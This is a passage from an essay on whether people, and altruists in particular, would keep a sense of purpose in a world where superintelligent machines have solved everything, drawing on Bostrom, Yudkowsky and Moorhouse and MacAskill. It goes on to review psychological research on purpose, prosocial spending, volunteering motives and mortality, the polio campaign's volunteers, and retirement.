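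Bostrom offers a broader answer in his idea of quiet values. He thinks urgent needs and horrors now hide subtler reasons for acting, as the sun hides the stars by day. These reasons include upholding a tradition or giving a beautiful shape to one's relations with other people. Once the urgent needs were gone, people could see these reasons and should give them more weight. Yudkowsky had made much the same point about people in danger. Bostrom adds that many of the quieter reasons call for a particular person to act, so people could contribute as well as care. But the subtle reasons would not themselves become stronger, so they could be the weightiest ones left and still not be weighty enough to build a life around.

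Alexander doubts that even Bostrom's natural examples would last. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands talent or training. If a computer could predict from people's genes and regimens exactly how much they would lift in a year, the winner would be whoever missed the fewest sessions. Religion might fare no better, because people who knew precisely how each act of worship worked might find going to church no more meaningful than doing their taxes. The suggestion he likes most, which Bostrom mentions almost in passing, is to have zones where the machines do not operate and a climber who falls really dies. Climbers there would need one another for rescue, but there would also be victims again. An altruist who wanted the zones in order to have someone to save would be asking for what Yudkowsky's impatient altruist refused.

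### Whether other people would still want us

Purpose that comes from helping other people lasts only as long as they prefer a person's help to a machine's. Greenberg described a friend who said she would still rather discuss her problems with him than with an AI, but that she wouldn't choose all of her friends over one. He wondered what she would say a year later. Bostrom accepts that AI companions might become better friends than humans, just as some people are already better friends than others. He isn't sure whether the common revulsion at the idea reflects a real value or only the habits of an older generation.

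*Varieties of Doom*, a LessWrong essay of November 2025, lists this fear first among the things people mean by AI "doom". The essay calls it "existential ennui" and imagines a time when machines can satisfy every desire at least as well as other humans can. Even if the machines were benevolent and generous, people would be left "wallowing in our own inferiority", and perhaps alone, since nobody would have a reason to put up with them. The essay also describes a future of ever more elaborate games, played largely to distract people from having no independent destiny. This is a hostile description of artificial purpose, and it fits the golf better than the wedding speech.

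This prediction about what people will want may be wrong. A couple who want their friend to speak at their wedding are not looking for the best available speaker, and parents do not compare their child's drawing with a professional's. Preferences like these could survive any improvement in machines. But they grow out of shared history, so they could weaken if people spent most of their time with machines and had little history with each other.

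### Weighing the loss

Hammerton mainly criticizes the book for never weighing these goods against one another. Bostrom suggests that rich experience might make up for a shortage of meaning, but readers can't tell whether it does without an account of how much each contributes to a good life. Hammerton also notes that Bostrom does not systematically defend his theory of meaning against its rivals, so a reader who sides with Metz has little reason to switch. Bostrom said in the interview that he was not arguing for a thesis and wanted readers to think the questions through for themselves.

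The omission hardly matters for some decisions. Bostrom thinks that getting rid of the bad things in human and animal life might be reason enough to want a solved world, whatever happened to meaning. But the weights matter a lot when deciding how much the machines should do once they exist. If human contribution is worth little, they should do everything they do better than people, but if it is worth a lot, they should hold back, as Yudkowsky proposed, even though the results would be somewhat worse. His formula also doesn't specify the value of human effort.

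Compensation may also be the wrong way to think about some losses. In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (2026), Lucas Scripter discusses people who lose their jobs to AI while others are still working. He accepts the common reply that they can find meaning elsewhere, in family, hobbies or civic life, but argues that this does not cancel the loss, because what gives a person's life meaning depends on its history. For example, someone who has spent thirty years becoming a good teacher cannot replace teaching with gardening and lose nothing.

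Scripter leaves discussion of the solved world to Bostrom and others, but the argument seems to apply to altruists who have built their lives around rescue. Yudkowsky's list would give them other things to care about, but they might still grieve for the work. On this view, the first generation would feel most of the loss, since people who grew up after the last rescue would have built their lives around something else.

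Some people might not regard the end of purpose as a loss. *Book review* on the Bayesian Investor blog notes that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose. The reviewer is puzzled that Bostrom treats this as a minor detail, since it seems a stronger argument than his main ones. Accepting it would remove the problem, but an altruist would have to give up what Yudkowsky hoped to preserve.

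### Will need run out?

All of this assumes that a solved world would have no one left to help. In a review for Arena Magazine, *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, Ginevra Davis objects that Bostrom considers only how humans would fare, although most minds in such a world would not be human. If so, altruists might have more to do than he supposes.

*No Easy Eutopia* (Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) makes the most detailed case that a seemingly perfect world could still be deeply flawed. It describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people at peace with one another and with nature, then lists ways it could go badly wrong without its inhabitants noticing. People might own digital minds and treat them as mere software. They might act on a false theory of well-being and fill the world with blissful beings who have no autonomy, or neglect bliss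 when it is all that matters. The first settlers of other star systems might unjustly divide up nearly all the resources anyone will ever have.

Slavery and the subjugation of women persisted because of what people believed, and greater wealth alone would not have ended them. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that even the victims often did not find these arrangements obviously wrong. A machine that removed every problem people recognised could likewise leave the unrecognised ones in place.

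They use a toy model to show how much a single flaw could reduce the value of the future. In the model, that value is the product of several factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5 but the average product is only about 0.03. A future better than 99.9% of the others scores about 0.48, while one better than three quarters of them scores about 0.034, or 7% as much. These low scores are mostly due to multiplying the factors. If value were the average of the five factors instead, a future with one factor at zero and the rest perfect would score 0.8 rather than 0.

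In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse acknowledged a "missing mood" in the framing, since a future that achieves only a tiny fraction of what is possible need not be barren or hollow. Mistreated digital minds would need rescuing, but altruists could improve a civilisation that is merely smaller or less varied than it could have been even if nobody in it were suffering.

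It also doesn't follow that humans would do the helping. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a society would probably reach a near-best future only by deliberately aiming at it. The version of their essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* adds that this society could consist of AI systems that had found the right moral view and acted on it. A superintelligence that could cure every disease might also be better than people at noticing which minds were suffering and reaching those on distant planets. Humans would have a more secure role if the answers to moral questions depended on what people came to value on reflection, because a machine could not then settle those questions without human participation.

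Even an endless supply of problems might not be enough. Mill had made improving the world his goal because he could never complete it. In 1826 he had plenty left to do but had stopped caring about it, so more abuses to reform would not have helped him.

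## What psychology shows about purpose and being needed

Psychologists can test parts of the dispute between Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who argue mostly from imagined cases. Mill's unhappiness as a young man is a real case, but only one. Psychologists have run experiments in which they handed people money to give away, and have tracked deaths among volunteers and pensioners over many years.

### Purpose and survival

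Yudkowsky took it as known that people with a purpose report greater well-being. Research on survival doesn't rely on such reports. In *Purpose in life is associated with mortality among community-dwelling older persons*, people with a strong sense of purpose (at the 90th percentile) died at about 57% of the rate of people with a weak one (at the 10th). The link persisted when the researchers adjusted for depressive symptoms, disability, chronic illness and income.

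This doesn't show that purpose prolongs life. Researchers can adjust only for the illnesses they know about, and someone whose health is failing may lose interest in making plans before a doctor notices anything. Purpose also tends to come with other advantages. In *Biopsychosocial Factors That Influence the Purpose in Life*, a survey of 1,330 people aged 55 to 84, purpose was associated with better physical health, optimism and support from friends. Purpose may also lead people to help others, as well as result from helping them. *Identifying pathways to increased volunteering in older US adults*, a study of 13,771 people, found that changes in purpose over four years predicted volunteering four years later.

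*Associations for Sense of Purpose with Smoking and Health Outcomes*, which combines several studies of adults with diabetes, notes that nearly all of those studies measured purpose by adapting the same short questionnaire. The questionnaire is part of a longer scale of psychological well-being, so anyone who correlates purpose with the whole scale is partly correlating purpose with itself. People rate statements such as "I have a sense of direction and purpose in my life". A campaigner against vaccines could agree with that as strongly as a nurse, because it doesn't mention whether the purpose helps anyone.

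This work therefore doesn't test Yudkowsky's presumption that a misguided purpose cheers people up as well as a sound one, because the results average over purposes of every kind. Testing it would require judging which purposes were sound, then comparing the people who held them with people who held misguided ones.

Another statement on the questionnaire is "I sometimes feel as if I've done all there is to do in life", and agreeing with it lowers the score. An altruist who truthfully agreed after the last rescue would lose points, however much they loved their friends or music. The scoring thus counts having something left to do as part of having a purpose, which is one of the things in dispute.

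### Whether giving makes the giver happier

In the best-known experiment on this, Dunn, Aknin and Norton (2008, *Spending money on others promotes happiness*) gave 46 people money and randomly assigned them to spend it on themselves or on somebody else. Those who spent it on somebody else ended up happier.

Forty-six people is a small sample, and later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. In *Prosocial spending encourages happiness*, Kim, Adams and colleagues (2022) closely repeated the experiment with 133 people. They found no significant difference using the original analysis, but found one on a more direct measure of happiness.

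*Does spending money on others promote happiness?* (2020) describes larger experiments whose plans the researchers registered in advance, so that they could not choose a flattering analysis afterwards. In one, 712 students bought something either for themselves or for a stranger in need, and those who bought for the stranger were happier just afterwards. In another, 1,950 adults only recalled a time when they had spent money on themselves or on someone else, and the two groups did not differ in happiness. The researchers suspected that people had not engaged with the task, so they revised it and repeated the experiment with 5,199 people. Those who recalled spending on someone else were then slightly happier.

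*The Emotional Rewards of Prosocial Spending Are Robust and Replicable* considers all 15 preregistered experiments available at the time and concludes that the effect is real. That is a favourable reading of evidence the review itself calls somewhat mixed. Proulx, Castaneto and colleagues (2025) looked at kindness more widely in *A narrative review of the consistency, rigor and generalizability of experiments*. Of the 71 experiments they counted, 19 were preregistered, and only about half of those 19 had enough participants. Most of the 19 concerned spending money, and only two included people outside rich Western societies. Giving money probably does make people slightly happier for a while. The evidence for other kinds of help is weaker, and these experiments provide little evidence about a life spent helping.

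Yudkowsky's altruists would need giving to feel good even when the recipient isn't in trouble. The 712 students bought for a stranger in need, so their result could depend on something like rescue. But *It's the Recipient That Counts* (Aknin, Sandstrom and colleagues, 2011) found that people felt better after recalling money they had spent on a close friend or relative than after recalling money spent on someone they knew less well. If closeness adds to the pleasure, some pleasure should remain when nobody is in danger, as readers assumed when they expected altruists to turn to giving. However, the finding depends on recall, the method that gave the weakest results in the large replications.

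### Whether the help must make a difference

In *Making a Difference Matters* (2013), Aknin, Dunn and colleagues tested whether givers need to believe their gift achieved something. They paid 120 people at a Canadian university ten dollars each and invited them to donate some of it. Half could give to UNICEF, whose appeal described a range of work for children. The other half could give to Spread the Net, an affiliated charity whose appeal explained how one bed net protects a child from malaria.

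People gave about five dollars on average to either charity. Those who gave more to Spread the Net reported higher well-being afterwards, even allowing for how happy they had been beforehand. With UNICEF, the size of the gift made no difference to how they felt. The appeals also differed in other ways, such as how specific they were about who would benefit, and people chose how much to give.

In a second experiment, 181 people recalled spending about twenty dollars on themselves, on someone else in a way that mattered to that person, or on someone else to no effect. Well-being was highest among those who recalled making a difference. Those who recalled spending on someone else to no effect felt no better than those who recalled spending on themselves. The experiment again relied on recall, and it had far fewer participants than the later replications.

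In a third experiment, described in *When Do Good Deeds Lead to Good Feelings?*, everyone played the same simple computer game, but only half the players knew that playing it did some good for others. Those who knew reported a better mood and a stronger sense of meaning. This is relevant to artificial purpose because Bostrom's golfers, like the other half, have a goal to pursue but nobody who benefits.

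These results favour the view that caring is not enough for altruists, who also want to contribute. But the researchers varied donors' beliefs about how their money helped. UNICEF's donors presumably helped children too, but had a vaguer idea of how. A convincing lie about bed nets might have made donors feel just as good, which fits Yudkowsky's suspicion that the good feeling comes from believing in a cause.

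No one also asked whether the child would have received a net anyway, the question that would trouble an altruist living alongside a superintelligence. A closer test would tell half the donors that a sponsor had promised to buy any net they didn't pay for. If those donors no longer took pleasure in giving, that would suggest people care whether the outcome depends on them. If they still enjoyed it, taking part might be enough for them.

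### The motives of volunteers

Yudkowsky warned against taking up a cause for one's own benefit. *Motives for Volunteering Are Associated With Mortality Risk in Older Adults*, by Konrath, Fuhrel-Forbis and colleagues, is the study that comes nearest to testing this. It uses a survey that has followed a large sample of people who finished high school in Wisconsin in 1957. In 2004, when most were about 65, they said whether they had volunteered in the past ten years and rated possible reasons for volunteering from 1 to 7.

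Four years later, 4.3% of those who had not volunteered were dead. So were 4.0% of the volunteers whose reasons were mainly about themselves, but only 1.6% of those whose reasons were mainly about other people. The researchers also sorted volunteers by the reason each had rated highest:

| Main reason for volunteering | Example | People | Died within four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social connection | People close to me value community service | 200 | 0.5% |
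| Altruistic values | I feel compassion toward people in need | 1,950 | 2.1% |
| Learning | I can explore my own strengths | 123 | 2.4% |
| Self-enhancement | It makes me feel needed | 428 | 3.3% |
| Self-protection | It is a good escape from my own troubles | 13 | 7.7% |
| Did not volunteer | | 2,384 | 4.3% |

At first sight this goes further than Yudkowsky did. He allowed that a cause chosen for its benefits might well deliver them, but here the people who wanted benefits for themselves seem to have missed out on one. Even with statistical controls for health, personality, wealth and many other factors, each extra point by which a person rated reasons about others above reasons about themselves went with 28% lower odds of dying. That estimate is quite uncertain, with a plausible range from 4% to 47%.

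The breakdown by motive is harder to reconcile with his view. The death rate was lowest among people who volunteered because those around them valued it, which is different from noticing that one cares about strangers. But that rate reflects one death among 200 people, and the high rate for self-protection reflects one death among 13. The difference between altruistic volunteers and those seeking self-enhancement could be due to chance. When Konrath and colleagues tested each motive separately, none of the self-oriented motives predicted death, and altruistic values did so only weakly.

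People also reported their motives after they had been volunteering, often for years. Someone who started out of loneliness and came to care about the work would count as altruistic, so the study doesn't show whether it is a mistake to *begin* for selfish reasons. The study has no data on whether the volunteering helped anyone, so its record of who died can't confirm or rule out Yudkowsky's main fear, that people who want to feel better will avoid finding out whether they are helping.

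*Is volunteering a public health intervention?* pooled five studies and found that volunteers' risk of dying was 22% lower than other people's, after adjustments. But three of the seven survival studies it examined found no link, and some of the difference may not come from volunteering, because people who are already ill are less able to volunteer.

### When the need ends

For one large group of volunteers, the need did end, or nearly so. President Franklin Roosevelt created the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in January 1938 to "lead, direct, and unify the fight" against polio, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Marching to a Different Mission*. The foundation attracted thousands of volunteers and paid for Jonas Salk's vaccine. National Geographic reports that the vaccine proved safe and effective in April 1955, after a trial involving more than 1.8 million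 children.

The sociologist David Sills studied the foundation's volunteers in his 1957 book *The Volunteers*. e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* uses this history to raise the question of what happens to volunteers' energy and devotion once they have done their job. The foundation found them new work. In an oral history held by Columbia University, the health campaigner Mary Lasker recalled that its head, Basil O'Connor, had called mental health the country's greatest single problem and was considering taking it on. He chose arthritis and birth defects instead. Lasker thought this a great shame and didn't know what had changed his mind.

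Her complaint shows that an organisation looking for a new cause to keep itself going may not pick the one that most needs help. But when the foundation's original problem was gone, O'Connor still had several serious diseases to choose from, so its history is a poor guide to a world in which every such problem has gone.

Earlier research had linked retirement to a weaker sense of purpose, but people often retire because they are ill or unhappy, which could explain the link. Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans (2021) addressed this problem in *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life*, a study of 8,113 American adults. They used differences in retirement that came from Social Security incentives, which push people to retire for reasons that have little to do with how purposeful they feel.

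They found that retirement considerably *increased* people's sense of purpose, mainly among poorer people who left jobs they disliked. This fits Bostrom's view that the end of paid work is a fairly superficial problem. It is less reassuring about people who loved their work, such as Scripter's teacher or an altruist who has spent a lifetime rescuing others.

A sense of purpose seems to vary little with age, even though older people tend to stop working and no longer have children who depend on them. *Purpose and Meaning in Life in Older Age* (Boreham, O'Gorman and Bailey, 2026) combined 401 studies covering 194,296 people and found a correlation of only 0.05 between age and purpose. Purpose may fall among the very old, who are the most likely to depend on others and have nobody depending on them.

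People who feel useless do fare badly. *Feelings of Usefulness to Others, Disability, and Mortality in Older Adults* (Gruenewald, Karlamangla and colleagues, 2007) followed 1,030 Americans in their seventies, selected for being unusually fit. At the start, 60 of them said they never or rarely felt useful to family and friends. Over the next seven years, their odds of dying, as opposed to staying about as physically able as before, were roughly three times those of people who frequently felt useful. The estimate adjusts for age, education, smoking, exercise, depressed mood and other factors, but because the group was so small, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 6.8.

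The 349 people who felt useful only *sometimes* were no more likely to die than those who felt useful often. If that is right, feeling useful some of the time may be enough, which would be good news for altruists in a world where no one needs rescuing. However, Gruenewald and colleagues note that studies of less healthy groups have found that the risk rises steadily as people feel less useful. Poor health that the researchers missed could also make people feel useless and then kill them. The same worry applies to *Changes in perceived uselessness and risks for mortality*, a national study of older people in China that linked lasting feelings of uselessness to higher mortality even after adjusting for more than two dozen other factors.

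It also isn't clear what people mean when they say they feel useful. A Japanese questionnaire reproduced in *Differences in physical activity and mental function according to the employment status* puts "I am useful to society" in the same score as "I feel I am needed". It also asks whether people or pets would be in trouble without the respondent, and whether they would miss the respondent. Someone can contribute without being needed, and friends can miss someone they could manage without. A single score doesn't show which of these matters, and machines would threaten some of them much more than others.

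Interviews in *Living Well with Dementia* offer a little evidence about what people miss when they are no longer needed. One person who loved knitting socks said "there is no one I could give them to". Another used to cook for the family, "and now nobody comes to eat my meals". Nobody was in danger without the socks or the meals. These people missed having someone to receive what they made, and a world without emergencies could still supply that, provided other people wanted those things. A third person had once trimmed trees, "and now they let me do the weeding". That sounds much like the "cute little roles" that Yudkowsky did not want for humanity.

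### From these people to a solved world

Everyone in these studies lived in a world where people still urgently needed help. A pensioner who feels useless today can see that other people are useful, and part of the pain may come from that comparison. That part might disappear if machines made everybody unnecessary at once. But it is equally possible that retired people cope well with idleness because they once did their share, or because their children are now doing theirs, and nobody would have either comfort in a world without urgent needs. These studies cannot show which effect would be larger.

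How people feel is also different from what Metz or Yudkowsky is asking about. Psychologists do try to measure more than pleasure. *Narcissism and Wellbeing*, a review of studies from several cultures, separates "feeling good" from "doing good", and counts meaning in life and a sense of accomplishment under the second. But a person can be wrong about having done good. Someone who writes to prisoners every week will feel useful even if a guard throws all the letters away, and a donor who never hears that their gift saved a child may feel nothing. On Metz's theory, as Hammerton describes it, the donor's gift is the one that adds meaning to a life, and no questionnaire would detect that.
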